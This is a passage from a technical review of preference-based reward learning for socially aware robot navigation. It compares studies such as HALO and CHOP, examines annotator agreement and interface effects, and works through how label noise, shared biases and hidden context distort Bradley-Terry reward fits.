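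Eight people then walked with a real robot running each of the four policies, without knowing which policy was running. They rated its comfort and naturalness separately from 1 to 5. The researchers added the two ratings and multiplied the sum by ten, giving a score from 20 to 100.

| Network | Handcrafted reward | Human-labelled reward |
|---|---:|---:|
| SRNN | 80 | 89 |
| Transformer | 86 | 93 |

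The human-labelled reward scored higher with both networks, by 9 points with one and 7 with the other. A 7-point gap is about a third of a point on each five-point question. With only eight participants and five tests per policy, the result is suggestive at best, although it is a little more convincing because it appeared with both networks.

In simulation, the researchers used a "social score" that combines travel time, closeness to people and failures. In a crowd of twenty, the SRNN network scored 81.2 with the handcrafted reward and 91.2 with human preferences. Replacing SRNN with the transformer while keeping a handcrafted reward raised the score to 94.3, a larger gain than SRNN got from the human labels.

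Even these pairs do not isolate the effect of the labels, because the learning algorithm changed along with the reward. The transformer with the handcrafted reward learned with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which discards old experience after each round of training, while both preference-trained robots used SAC. Some or all of the ten points might therefore come from SAC. Training the handcrafted version with SAC too would have separated the effect of the reward from that of the algorithm.

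### What people noticed when they walked with the robot

Unlike the SPLC study, the FAPL study also collected ratings from people who met the robot. Ten participants with an average age of about 22 walked through a large open space in two groups while the robot crossed it using FAPL, APL or SARL. The order was random, and nobody knew which policy was running.

Wang and colleagues split the answers by whether the participant had been within 0.6 metres of the robot for more than two seconds. Those who had clearly preferred FAPL for comfort and naturalness. The others saw little difference in comfort, which the researchers attributed to a lack of direct experience with the robot. One participant liked FAPL because it turned aside early enough to leave room. Another complained that SARL kept stopping abruptly.

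A hardware safeguard may have contributed to the abrupt stops. The researchers made the robot halt whenever its policy called for a turn of more than 90 degrees. Policies trained on the handcrafted reward are prone to sharp turns, so the safeguard could have replaced an odd manoeuvre with the sudden stop that annoyed people. Avoiding such turns would still be an advantage of the learned reward, but the ratings exaggerate the difference if the safeguard made SARL look worse than it was.

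Both studies measured comfort among a few young adults, and the raters who trained FAPL also worked or studied in robotics. If the participants and raters had similar tastes, the participants' approval of the robot would not show that the reward suited other people, such as hospital patients, who might have wanted something different.

### From five questions to a ranking of 25 actions

HALO's annotators did not compare two clips. They looked at images from the robot's camera, recorded while a person drove it by remote control, and answered five questions about the moment shown:

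1. Can the robot turn left?
2. Can it turn right?
3. Can it slow down?
4. Can it speed up?
5. Is it in immediate danger or behaving suboptimally?

The recordings came mainly from SCAND, a public dataset of robots driven around a university campus in Austin, Texas. The annotators labelled 25 of its 139 scenes, about 107,000 frames. They could carry their answers forward from frame to frame until something changed, such as a pedestrian stepping into view, so they made far fewer separate judgements than there were frames. Seneviratne and colleagues added about 33,000 frames from 116 scenes of their own. Around 100 of these scenes were short runs that would have ended in a collision or other unsafe behaviour, which was rare in SCAND because its drivers were careful.

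A program turned each set of answers into a ranking. It started from a reference action, normally the speed *v\** and turning rate *ω\** that the human driver had chosen. If the annotator flagged danger, the program substituted a corrective action, typically slower and with a sharp turn. It then laid out five speeds and five turning rates around the reference, making 25 candidate actions, and weighted each by its distance from the reference:

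$$P(v,\omega) \propto \exp\left(-\frac{|v-v^*|}{\tau_v}\right)\exp\left(-\frac{|\omega-\omega^*|}{\tau_\omega}\right)$$

The answers to the first four questions determined the two temperatures, $\tau_v$ and $\tau_\omega$, which control how quickly the weight falls. When an annotator indicated a direction, the program set the temperature so that this direction received at least 95 percent of the probability. When the annotator had no preference, the program used a higher temperature, which spread the weight more evenly.

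Suppose the temperatures are 0.2 metres per second for speed and 0.5 radians per second for turning. An action 0.2 metres per second slower than the reference, with a turning rate that differs by 0.25 radians per second, gets a weight of $e^{-1} \times e^{-0.5}$, or about 0.22 times the reference's. The program also scaled the scores up when more of the four answers were yes and made them negative when the annotator flagged danger. The reference action always ranked first.

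HALO fits its reward model to the rankings with the Plackett-Luce model, which extends the Bradley-Terry model to more than two options. Plackett-Luce treats a ranking as a series of choices, first of the best of 25 actions, then of the best of the remaining 24, and so on. A ranking of 25 actions contains 300 pairs, but the annotator supplied only five answers, so the driver's recorded action and the weighting formula determined most of the order.

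Asking whether a robot can turn left leaves less room for taste than asking which behaviour is better. Two annotators who disagree about how politely a robot should pass a visitor will probably agree that it cannot turn left into a wall. The fifth question is more open, since people may differ over what counts as suboptimal. HALO did not measure agreement between annotators, so the size of the difference is unknown.

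### Ten runs in each real scene

A wheeled robot then drove through three real settings: an outdoor crosswalk with pedestrians, a pavement in low light and an indoor hallway with glass walls. Each method had ten runs per setting, and a run succeeded if the robot reached the goal without colliding. The dynamic window approach (DWA) in the last two columns is a conventional planner that does not learn a policy.

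| Scene | IQL, handcrafted | IQL, human | TD3+BC, handcrafted | TD3+BC, human | DWA alone | DWA, human |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Crosswalk | 50% | 80% | 0% | 10% | 80% | 70% |
| Low light | 10% | 90% | 0% | 70% | 100% | 70% |
| Glass hallway | 0% | 80% | 0% | 10% | 0% | 40% |

With IQL, the robot trained on the human-labelled reward succeeded in 25 of 30 runs, and the one trained on the handcrafted reward succeeded in 6. At the crosswalk, the gap was only three runs, and chance would produce a gap at least that wide about a third of the time if the rewards were equally good. In the other two scenes, chance would produce gaps as large as those observed about once in a thousand trials. These odds account for chance variation in the test runs but not in training. Seneviratne and colleagues noticed that one saved version of the model did better outdoors and another did better around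 people indoors, so the choice of version could have changed the results considerably.

In HALO, as in SPLC, the results depended on the algorithm. Robots trained with the same human-labelled reward succeeded in 83 percent of runs under IQL and 30 percent under TD3+BC. The handcrafted reward failed in every run under TD3+BC, so the annotators' labels are unlikely to explain the poor results with that algorithm.

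The glass hallway shows that people can improve a reward for reasons that have little to do with preferences. The handcrafted reward measured distance to obstacles with LiDAR, a laser sensor that struggles to detect glass. An annotator looking at a camera image can see a glass wall and report that the robot cannot turn that way. Part of the human-labelled reward's advantage in that hallway therefore came from using a camera instead of a laser. An engineer who got the same information from a better sensor might have closed much of the gap without human labels.

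The learned reward also covered less of the task than a full human-labelled preference reward would. HALO's policies kept the handcrafted terms for distance to the goal and for heading, and the human-labelled score replaced the obstacle penalty. The published formula also drops the smoothness penalty, so the two rewards differed in more than where their information about obstacles came from. Keeping the goal terms protects against some of the harm that overcautious labels could do, because a robot that stands still gets no closer to its destination. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise added a human-labelled reward to an existing task reward, and the simulated robot took shorter paths and succeeded more often.

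Human labels had their weakest result with the conventional planner. Replacing its usual obstacle cost with the learned reward lowered its success rate from 80 to 70 percent at the crosswalk and from 100 to 70 percent in low light, but raised it from 0 to 40 percent beside the glass. The researchers observed that in low light, the planner with the human-labelled reward stayed far from pedestrians, even when it had to correct its course towards the goal afterwards. People may have preferred that robot, but the researchers did not ask them.

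### A million comparisons between possible paths

CHOP is the only one of the four studies with published figures for agreement between annotators. It also uses SCAND, but its annotators judged paths that the robot could have taken at a given moment. Each camera image came with four candidates: the recorded path, versions rotated to the left and right, and a path to a point that an annotator had clicked. The annotator could choose to stop the robot instead of clicking a point.

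The software drew two of these paths on the image at a time, and an annotator picked the safer or more appropriate one. Each image had four paths and therefore six pairs, so the 187,920 images produced 1,127,520 comparisons. There were eight annotators, two for each scene. The people who clicked on destinations did not judge the resulting paths, so they could not favour their own suggestions.

Seneviratne and colleagues report 79.3 percent agreement among annotators and a kappa of 0.72, which together imply chance agreement of about 26 percent. Chance agreement for a choice between two paths would normally be about 50 percent, and kappa would then be only 0.59. The 26 percent fits a choice among four options, so the reported figures may describe which of the four paths each annotator liked best. Either way, annotators disagreed in about a fifth of cases, and their labels still helped the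 robots.

CHOP's reward model correctly predicted the annotators' choices in 83.0 percent of comparisons it had not seen in training, where guessing would get half right. This is evidence that the labels were not mostly random errors. It doesn't rule out a shared bias, because a model that learned the annotators' common mistakes would also predict those mistakes in new comparisons.

An earlier version of the study, which used the human labels only to select paths for imitation, gives better evidence that the labels reflected a physical property of the paths. The researchers fine-tuned three existing navigation policies, OmniVLA, ViNT and GNM, on the preferred paths and tested them on unseen SCAND recordings. Planned paths with less clearance than the robot's width became 63 percent less common for OmniVLA, 26 percent for ViNT and 60 percent for GNM. LiDAR measured the distances, so the annotators'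 opinions did not affect the measurements. The annotators, judging a flat image, had evidently chosen paths that were further from obstacles.

### Real runs with people in the way

In the latest version, a four-legged robot ran the same three policies in three indoor scenes with people walking towards it. It made five runs for each combination of policy, scene and training method, 135 in all.

| Training | Successful runs | Success rate |
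|---|---:|---:|
| Original policies | 9 of 45 | 20.0% |
| Fine-tuned on preferred paths | 22 of 45 | 48.9% |
| Trained with the learned reward | 25 of 45 | 55.6% |

Only the last row tests a human-labelled preference reward. In the middle row, the labels determined which path the policy should imitate. The learned reward's gain over the original policies has an approximate 95 percent interval of 17 to 54 points. It beat fine-tuning by three runs, with an interval of −14 to +27 points, so the trial does not show which use of the labels is better.

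Even the first interval is probably too narrow, because it treats all 45 runs as independent, and five runs of one policy in one scene tend to end alike. In the earlier version, where the original policies also averaged 20 percent success, they failed all five runs in six of the nine combinations of policy and scene. Fine-tuning improved five of the nine combinations, left three at zero and made one worse. Only OmniVLA and GNM improved. ViNT fell from two successful runs to one (40 to 20 percent) in the only scene where it had succeeded, and Seneviratne and colleagues suggest that its basic navigation was too weak for preferences to correct.

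The definition of success is also more lenient here than in SPLC. A run counts as a success if the robot ends within 0.5 metres of its goal, and collisions are reported separately. When a person had to intervene to keep the robot from hitting someone, the researchers recorded a collision, removed the obstacle and let the run continue. The success rates are therefore not comparable with SPLC's.

SCAND's drivers seldom stopped, but CHOP's annotators often chose stopping as the best option in crowded or ambiguous scenes. The fine-tuned robots learned to wait for people to pass, and CHOP attributes some of the extra successes and fewer collisions to this. In SPLC, by contrast, the robot trained on human labels under TD3+BC often waited until time ran out. Annotators' preference for caution can evidently help or hurt, depending on whether the original policy was too bold and how the training method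 uses the labels.

CHOP's gains cannot all be credited to the annotators' choices, because the fine-tuned policies received an extra round of training on SCAND images and the original policies did not. Fine-tuning the original policies on the recorded paths, with the same images and number of training steps, would show how much the annotators' choice of path contributed.

The dataset could also support a more direct test of subjectivity. SCAND includes LiDAR readings, so a program could label the same million pairs by clearance and progress, and researchers could train the same policies on the human labels and on the program's labels. With two annotators per scene, they could also train separate policies on each annotator's labels. If those policies failed in different ways, the differences between annotators would have affected the robot's behavior.

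## What studies of annotators show

CHOP's annotators disagreed in about a fifth of cases, but the reasons can't be determined from that figure alone. Annotators may want different things from a robot, or the same annotator may answer differently when shown the same pair again. A two-dimensional image may make a gap look wider than it is. Annotators may also judge by criteria the researchers did not intend, such as how tidy a path looks.

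### Asking the same person twice

For *SocNav1*, Manso, Núñez and colleagues (2019) asked twelve people in Spain to score overhead drawings of rooms containing a robot, walls, objects and people. The annotators set a slider between 0 (unacceptable) and 100 (perfect) according to how much the robot disturbed the people. Three of them scored the same 522 drawings, and each of the three also scored 200 drawings twice.

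The researchers calculated a weighted kappa, which counts a small difference in score as a smaller disagreement than a large one. Between pairs of annotators it was 0.61, 0.71 and 0.71. Between an annotator's first and second answers it was 0.76, 0.81 and 0.84. Rearranging the formula for kappa makes the two sets easier to compare:

$$1 - \kappa = \frac{\text{observed disagreement}}{\text{disagreement expected by chance}}$$

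This ratio averages 0.32 between different annotators and 0.20 between the same annotator's repeated answers. If chance disagreement was about the same in both cases, annotators disagreed with their own earlier answers about three-fifths as much as they disagreed with each other. By this rough measure, stable differences between annotators account for less than half of the disagreement.

Some of that smaller part came from how people used the slider. Two of the three people gave more extreme scores than the third, although all three scored about 320 of the 500 drawings above 50. When comparing two segments, someone who avoids extreme scores can give exactly the same answers as someone who favours them.

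Agreement would probably be lower for a robot in a real lobby. The annotators had guidelines to treat a robot as more disturbing the closer it was to people and to score a collision as 0. They could also skip any drawing they were unsure about. Three of the twelve worked on the project, and the others studied computer science. The drawings contained no movement, so nobody had to judge speed or abrupt turns. *StARS* (2026) still uses the dataset to model individual differences in what people find appropriate.

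### Rating whole runs

In *Towards Data-Driven Metrics for Social Robot Navigation Benchmarking*, Bachiller-Burgos, Bernardet and colleagues (2025) collected ratings to train a network to score a robot's whole run as people would. Forty-nine people watched videos showing the runs from above, each with a description of the robot's task, and scored the runs from 0 (extremely bad) to 1 (extremely good). Every survey included the same 15 control videos, five of which appeared twice.

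Only 22 of the 49 people passed the researchers' checks. Fifteen had not answered all the control questions. Of the other 34, eight (almost a quarter) had a kappa below 0.1 between their first and second answers, which is little more consistent than guessing. Six had a kappa below 0.2 with the group's average. Two people may have failed both checks, since only 12 of the 34 were excluded. The self-consistency check is weak, however, because it used only five repeated videos, and one changed answer can change kappa a lot.

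Comparing annotators with the group can also exclude people because their preferences are unusual. An annotator who likes a robot to pass briskly could answer with perfect consistency and still fail the comparison if most people want more room. The 4,402 ratings that remained, out of 6,481, therefore probably understate how much people differ.

A model can predict a group's average rating well and still predict individual ratings poorly. The network that Bachiller-Burgos and colleagues trained was off by an average of 0.16 on single ratings in the test set and 0.05 on the mean ratings of the control videos. This comparison is loose because the two sets contain different runs.

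For *Metrics vs Surveys* (2025), Trepella, Martini and colleagues recorded a wheeled robot in eight situations, such as overtaking someone in a corridor or turning a blind corner, with three controller settings in each. Seventy people from Italy, Spain and France watched overhead animations of the 24 runs. They rated each run for friendliness, smoothness and how early the robot acted to avoid collisions, and in seven of the situations also for unobtrusiveness. In every situation, the ratings of the three runs differed by more than chance would explain, and the researchers conclude that the ratings are not merely a set of subjective biases.

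That conclusion applies to the group's average and is a poor guide to individual preferences. Suppose 70 people vote between two runs and 50 prefer the first. A vote this lopsided would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times, yet two voters picked at random would agree only 59 percent of the time. A researcher who collects one label per pair records only one person's preference.

### The same paths in a headset and on a screen

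In *The Impact of VR and 2D Interfaces on Human Feedback*, de Heuvel, Marta and colleagues (2025) tested whether the way people watch a robot changes their answers by showing them the same pairs of paths in three ways. In each pair, a small simulated robot drove twice from the same start to the same goal, past boxes and one person standing still. The researchers had removed all paths with collisions, so people could judge only the driving style.

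Thirty-one participants, with an average age of about 25, each judged 25 pairs three times:

- in a virtual-reality headset, standing where the simulated person stood;
- on a flat screen, as a video from that person's viewpoint;
- on a flat screen, as a video from above.

The study randomised the order of the three blocks and of the pairs within each block, so practice and tiredness should not have favoured one interface. Participants had to watch both paths before choosing, and could not replay them or call a tie. The study produced 31 × 75 = 2,325 labels.

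Participants changed their answers on almost a third of the pairs when the interface changed. Their answers matched on 69.2 percent of pairs between the headset and the view from above, 68.6 percent between the headset and the first-person video, and 67.0 percent between the two screen views.

Some of those answers might have changed even if the interface had stayed the same, but the study cannot show how many, because nobody saw a pair twice in the same interface. If a participant had a stable preference on every pair but gave the opposite answer 19 percent of the time, whatever the interface, two rounds of her answers would match in 0.81² + 0.19² = 0.69 of pairs, which is the observed figure. Answers from the two screen views also matched each other no better than either set matched those from the headset, as one would expect if people were simply inconsistent.

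The participants also varied in how often their answers matched, with standard deviations of 9.6 to 14.2 points. Chance could account for much of this variation, which de Heuvel's team call considerable. Someone whose true agreement rate is 69 percent will typically score about 9 points above or below that on any 25 pairs.

The direction of the changes is better evidence that the interface affected people's answers. When a participant's answers differed between the headset and a screen, the path they chose on the screen tended to be shorter and straighter, and sometimes brought the robot closer to the person. Random mistakes would not consistently favour one kind of path. De Heuvel and colleagues did not test these differences for statistical significance, because they had not controlled how the two paths in a pair differed. Participants also said they felt more confident in the headset,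 but that does not make their answers there more accurate.

### Three robots from three sets of labels

The researchers fitted a separate reward model to the labels from each interface and used each model to train a policy. They trained a fourth policy without labels. The table gives averages over 1,000 simulated runs per policy.

| Measure | No labels | Headset | View from above | First-person video |
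|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Success rate | 94.8% | 94.2% | 94.1% | 94.9% |
| Collision rate | 5.2% | 5.8% | 5.8% | 4.9% |
| Time | 9.8 s | 9.6 s | 9.7 s | 11.0 s |
| Path length | 4.9 m | 4.9 m | 4.9 m | 5.4 m |
| Closest distance to the person | 1.25 m | 1.33 m | 1.20 m | 1.28 m |

The success rates differ by less than one percentage point, and chance variation between test runs could produce a gap of about two points. However, the policy trained on headset labels kept 13 centimetres further from the person than the one trained on the view from above, and the policy trained on first-person video took more than a second longer than the others. Only one policy is listed per interface, so some of these differences may come from chance variation in training.

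This is a rare study of subjectivity in which researchers changed how people judged and then measured the robot's success. Labels that differed on almost a third of pairs changed how the robot behaved but left its success rate about the same. However, the design protected the success rate, because the annotators never saw a collision and the learned reward had a weight of only 0.2, against 0.8 for a handcrafted reward for reaching the goal and avoiding collisions. The same differences in labels might do more harm to a robot trained on labels alone.

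### In the same room as the robot

People who judge videos, animations or a virtual scene know that the robot cannot run into them. *Bi3* (Stratton, Singamaneni and colleagues, 2026) instead collected impressions from people who had just shared a space with a robot. Two participants at a time built towers of blocks in an area 3.5 metres square while a robot drove between the workstations. They did this five times, each with a different control program, and afterwards rated the robot on a nine-point scale for qualities such as "scary" and "awkward". The published ratings come from 17 people in Michigan and 40 in Toulouse.

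In Toulouse, average discomfort ranged from 2.28 with one program to 3.20 with another. Among people who met the same program, the standard deviation was 1.05 to 1.60, so individual ratings typically differed by more than the averages for the best and worst programs did. No two encounters were identical, though, so this spread reflects differences in what the robot did near each person as well as in how people judged it.

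The program with the lowest average discomfort in Toulouse had the highest in Michigan. However, all five Michigan averages lie within 0.3 points of each other, a spread that chance could easily produce with 17 people. The sites also used different robots, weighing 227 kilograms in Toulouse and 25 in Michigan. Stratton and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot attribute the differences between the sites to either culture or the robot.

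Another drawback of ratings from people who meet a robot is that each encounter usually has only one or two witnesses. The SEAN Together dataset, which *A Causal Approach to Predicting and Improving Human Perceptions* (2026) analyses, contains 2,964 eight-second samples from 60 people who followed a robot through a virtual warehouse. Each sample has a single rating of the robot's performance, from the person following it, so nobody can calculate how well different people would have agreed.

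### Criteria the designers did not intend

Annotators can be consistent and agree with each other while judging something other than what the researchers plan to measure. In the test set of Bachiller-Burgos and colleagues, reaching the goal correlated only 0.37 with people's scores, so success alone accounted for about 13 percent of the variation. Collisions with people correlated −0.39 with the scores. These researchers wanted an overall judgement and got one, but a robot trained on such judgements would learn much besides success.

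Annotators and engineers can also understand the same word differently. Trepella and colleagues expected smoothness ratings to correlate with the total amount of turning in a run. But of their eleven standard measures, only the time taken to reach the goal clearly correlated with those ratings. An engineer who asked for smooth driving in order to reduce turning might therefore have received labels that mostly favoured quick arrival.

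In the Bi3 experiment, three of the programs moved the robot in broadly similar ways on measures such as speed, acceleration and closest distance. Yet average discomfort with them in Toulouse was 2.28, 2.35 and 3.20, so the participants were evidently reacting to something those measures capture poorly. In comments that may explain the difference, they described the program with the lowest discomfort score as smoother than the others, and many of their complaints about the one with the highest score were that it was less responsive or came too close.

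Asking annotators more specific questions can help separate some criteria. *A Graph Neural Network to Model Disruption in Human-Aware Robot Navigation* (2021) introduced a dataset in which six people scored 13,406 samples of a moving robot against two statements. The first was that the robot did not disturb anyone in the room, and the second added that it was moving efficiently towards its goal. An annotator who thinks a hesitant robot disturbs no one but moves inefficiently can record both judgements with two scores, whereas a single preference label forces her to decide how much each quality counts.

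Researchers may not share one standard either. *On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback*, by Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues, lists disagreement between researchers and their annotators as a separate problem. Its example comes from work on language models by Ziegler and colleagues. Hired annotators agreed with the researchers on 38 percent of judgements in one task and 46 percent in another, but the researchers agreed with each other only 60 percent of the time on a small subset of the tasks.

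### Disagreement without error

If one visitor wants a robot to pass at 0.6 metres and another at 1.2 metres, they will give opposite labels when comparing a path that passes at 0.7 metres with one that passes at 1.1 metres. Their kappa on such pairs would be zero or lower, even though each label correctly records what that person wants. Filtering out whichever visitor disagrees with the majority would raise the measured agreement without removing any mistakes.

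Zhang, Che and colleagues (2026) build this distinction into their method in *RobotEQ 3.0*. Ten people looked at pictures of 1,800 everyday scenes and chose which of five robot actions they preferred in each. The researchers treat differences between people as preferences. They measure noise only from 20 scenes that everyone judged twice, and give less weight to people whose answers changed. The task used still pictures and involved no navigation, but the same procedure would work with pairs of segments.

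Information about a person can help predict her choices, which suggests that differences between people are not only noise. Zhang and colleagues gave 18 AI models each participant's answers to a questionnaire about personality, trust in robots and similar traits. The models' scores for predicting that participant's choices rose by 2 to 17 points on a 100-point scale. The gains are somewhat inflated because the researchers tried ten versions of each profile and reported the best one. They also chose the ten participants from twenty volunteers to be as different as possible, so a typical group would probably disagree less.

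Repeating a question does not reveal errors that an annotator makes both times. If she overlooks the same pedestrian twice, she will seem consistent, and this method would record her oversight as a preference.

Inconsistent annotators can also skew ratings in one direction. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, analysed ratings of how harmful written prompts were. The less consistent half of the annotators gave ratings about 13 points lower on a 100-point scale than the more consistent half. The study concerned text rather than robots, and the scale itself may explain part of the gap, since someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Still, the result suggests that unreliable annotators may add more than random errors. For example, if careless annotators of robot videos tended to overlook near misses, their labels would favour bold driving.

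### Agreement without accuracy

Annotators' accuracy can be checked only against a record of what really happened, which exists for some questions about robots. *Why Robots Are Bad at Detecting Their Mistakes* (2025) describes a test in which 17 people watched videos of others talking to a robot and tried to tell from the speakers' faces and body language whether the robot had made a mistake. Individual accuracy ranged from 35 to 70 percent, and on average only half the viewers spotted a given miscommunication. They agreed most on some of the videos without mistakes, where the speaker's face tended to be neutral. If viewers take a neutral face as a sign that the robot made no mistake, they will agree on the wrong answer whenever a speaker hides her confusion.

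Navigation annotators may share a blind spot of this kind when they all watch from above. The headset study suggests that people accept shorter paths and closer passes when they look down on a scene than when they stand in it. Trepella and colleagues acknowledge that their animations lack the psychological effect of sharing a space with the robot. Annotators who all watched such animations could agree closely on a passing distance that many of them would find uncomfortable in person. More annotators with the same view would not reveal the problem, but showing some of the pairs in a headset or staging them with a real robot could.

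## When label errors average out and when they bias the reward

Chen and colleagues trace reward bias to "the inherent subjectivity of human annotators". Disagreement between annotators may or may not bias a reward, depending on whether the errors are random or lean one way, whether the annotators want the same thing, and whether the reward model assumes a correct account of how people judge. We can work through these cases with a few numbers using the Bradley-Terry model.

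### Random flips

Suppose an annotator prefers segment A with probability *p* but presses the wrong key with probability *e*, whatever the segments contain. The chance that her label favours A becomes

$$p' = (1-e)\,p + e\,(1-p) = (1-2e)\,p + e$$

A standard fit does not account for the slips and treats *p'* as her real preference, so it gives the two segments a reward difference of ln(*p'*/(1 − *p'*)). The table shows the result when she slips on one pair in five (*e* = 0.2).

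| True difference in reward | Chance of choosing A | Chance after flips | Fitted difference | Share of true difference |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.30 | 59% |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 57% |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.99 | 49% |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.79 | 1.32 | 33% |
| 8 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.39 | 17% |

The better segment still gets the higher score at any flip rate below one half, but flips make labels less informative. On close calls, the better segment's margin in the labels shrinks to 60 percent of its former size, so researchers need about 1/0.6², or 2.8, times as many labels to detect it as reliably.

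Extra labels do not undo the shrinkage, however. Even with a million of them, the fitted difference in the fourth row would be 1.32 instead of 4. This can change which policy is best, because large differences shrink more than small ones and a robot adds up rewards over a whole run. Shrinking every difference by the same factor would be harmless, since multiplying all rewards by one positive number leaves the best policy unchanged.

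Suppose a close pass carries a penalty of 4 relative to a segment of free driving, and a segment spent waiting carries a penalty of 1. A robot that must either squeeze past someone or wait for three segments should wait, since 3 is less than 4. If annotators compare each behaviour only with free driving, the fitted penalties are 1.32 for the close pass and 0.57 for each wait. Three waits then total 1.71, which is more than 1.32, so the robot squeezes past even though the reward model ranks all three kinds of segment correctly.

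This result depends on which pairs annotators compare. If they also compare waiting with close passes equally often, no set of scores matches all the flipped probabilities, and the best fit gives a penalty of about 1.50 for a close pass and 0.45 for a wait. Three waits then total about 1.34, less than one close pass, so the robot correctly waits.

Researchers who know the flip rate can build it into the fit and recover the true differences. Christiano and colleagues did something similar by assuming that 10 percent of answers were random, which amounts to a flip rate of 5 percent. The correction fails if annotators make more errors on some kinds of segment than on others, because a single rate then doesn't describe their errors.

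### A bias that everyone shares

Let a path's reward be its progress minus a charge *c* for each unit of closeness to people. Path A makes progress of 2 with closeness of 1, and path B makes progress of 0.5 with closeness of 0:

$$R_A - R_B = (2 - c) - 0.5 = 1.5 - c$$

If the intended penalty is 1, path A is better by 0.5. If every annotator applies a penalty of 3, path B appears better by 1.5, and annotators choose A only 18 percent of the time. A hundred labels would measure that share to within about 8 percentage points, and ten thousand to within 0.8, so collecting more labels would only make the researchers more certain of the mistaken conclusion that B is better.

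A shared bias does not always change the robot's choice. Annotators who applied a penalty of 1.4 would still favour A, because the ranking reverses only above 1.5. Even a slightly excessive penalty would reverse some choices in a crowd with many near-equal paths, but a much larger excess might reverse none in an open hall.

Calling a penalty of 3 an error also assumes that 1 is correct. Chen and colleagues chose how much closeness counts when they designed their labelling program. Risky closeness can shift a label by at most 0.1, which is too little to reverse a preference for the segment with more progress. In the comparison above, the program would label path A as preferred however much annotators disliked the close pass.

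### Two groups in one dataset

Now suppose half the annotators apply a penalty of 1 and the other half a penalty of 3. The first group chooses path A 62 percent of the time and the second 18 percent, so with equal numbers of labels from each group, A wins about 40 percent of the pooled comparisons. A single reward fitted to these labels gives B a score 0.40 higher than A, although half the annotators prefer A.

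On this pair, the pooled labels look just like those of one person who applies a penalty of 1.9, and no amount of further data would reveal the two groups. Path A would get most of the labels only if about 72 percent of annotators favoured it, because people who favour A do so only mildly and often choose B, whereas people who favour B rarely choose A.

Whether the result is wrong depends on the building owner's goal. Path A is worth 1 to the first group and −1 to the second, an average of 0, while B is worth 0.5 to everyone. An owner who wants the highest average satisfaction should choose B. An owner who has decided that the charge should be 1 will find the learned reward biased, even though every annotator reported her own wishes accurately.

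The answer also depends on how many labels each group supplied. If the group that charges 3 supplied four-fifths of them, A's share would fall to 27 percent. Researchers can avoid this confusion by keeping each annotator's labels together and estimating separate charges. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) simulates labels grouped this way. Its annotators share one reward but differ in a second, personal one, and each set of labels comes from a single combination of the two. In one version the mix is also uneven, and most of the personal rewards account for only a tenth as many sets as the dominant one.

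### Hidden context and the Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that influences a label but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the annotator's identity, mood or reading of the instructions. The paper proves that a standard Bradley-Terry fit ranks options by their Borda count, which is the average probability that an option wins against the other options. The proof assumes that data is unlimited, that all pairs are compared equally often, and that the reward model is flexible enough to give each option any score.

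Ranking by Borda count can produce odd results. Suppose 60 percent of annotators rank a robot that cuts through a gap first, one that goes around second, and one that stops third. The other 40 percent rank going around first, stopping second, and cutting through third. Each annotator always answers according to their ranking.

| Behaviour | Wins against cutting through | Wins against going around | Wins against stopping | Borda count |
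|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Cutting through | – | 60% | 60% | 0.60 |
| Going around | 40% | – | 100% | 0.70 |
| Stopping | 40% | 0% | – | 0.20 |

Going around gets the highest reward, although 60 percent of annotators prefer cutting through. If the researchers had left out the clips of robots stopping, cutting through would have got the highest reward. The learned ranking of two behaviours can therefore depend on which other behaviours are in the recordings, even if the annotators' opinions stay the same.

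Annotators can also exploit the rule by misreporting their preferences. If the 60 percent pretended to prefer stopping to going around, the count for going around would drop to 0.40 and their favourite would win. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out this incentive, which is well known from research on voting.

A Borda count records how often people prefer an option and does not directly account for how much they care. Suppose four in five visitors value a brisk pass at 1 and a wide berth at 0.8, while the fifth, who walks with a stick, values the brisk pass at −4 and the wide berth at 1. The wide berth has the higher average value, 0.84 against 0. But if everyone answers consistently, the brisk pass wins 80 percent of comparisons and gets the higher reward.

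Some inconsistency would help here. If these people answered as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, the first four would choose the brisk pass only 55 percent of the time because they hardly care, and the fifth would almost never choose it. The brisk pass would then win just 44 percent of comparisons. Filtering out annotators who contradict themselves on close comparisons could remove the only evidence of how strongly people feel.

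Siththaranjan and colleagues ran a simulation with options numbered from 0 to 1. Everyone values an option below 0.8 at its own number. From 0.8 upwards, half the annotators value an option at twice its number and the other half value it at zero, so its average value still equals its number. However, the fitted reward closely followed the Borda count, which drops from 0.90 to 0.45 at option 0.8. By that count, option 1 ranks level with option 0.45, even though it has the highest average value.

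If hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every option, independently, the fitted reward generally ranks options by their average value. Disagreement about closeness does not meet this condition, because annotators who assign it penalties of 1 and 3 disagree only about paths that pass near people. Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons with hidden context, even with unlimited data. Researchers would need more information, such as annotators' identities or ratings of how much each option matters to them.

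### Do people compare outcomes or decisions?

Even a single annotator with stable wishes can mislead a reward model that misinterprets her answers. The Bradley-Terry fit described so far assumes that she compares *partial return*, the total reward collected within each segment. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people instead compare *regret*, which measures how far a segment falls short of the best possible behaviour. When actions have predictable results,

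$$\text{regret} = V^*(\text{start}) - \big[\,\text{reward in segment} + V^*(\text{end})\,\big]$$

where $V^*$ is the total reward that the best policy would collect from that point on.

Suppose a robot starts ten seconds from its goal and receives a reward of −1 for every second until it arrives. In one four-second segment it drives straight towards the goal, and in another it drives directly away. Both segments have a partial return of −4, so the standard model predicts that annotators will split evenly between them. The first segment has a regret of −10 − (−4 − 6) = 0. The second ends fourteen seconds from the goal, so its regret is −10 − (−4 − 14) = 8, and the regret model predicts that almost everyone will choose the first.

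Knox and colleagues make the same point with two segments of a car driving. In the first, the car speeds towards a brick wall but has not yet hit it. In the second, it escapes a crash with a scrape. The first has the higher partial return because only the scrape has been penalised so far, but most people would presumably prefer the second.

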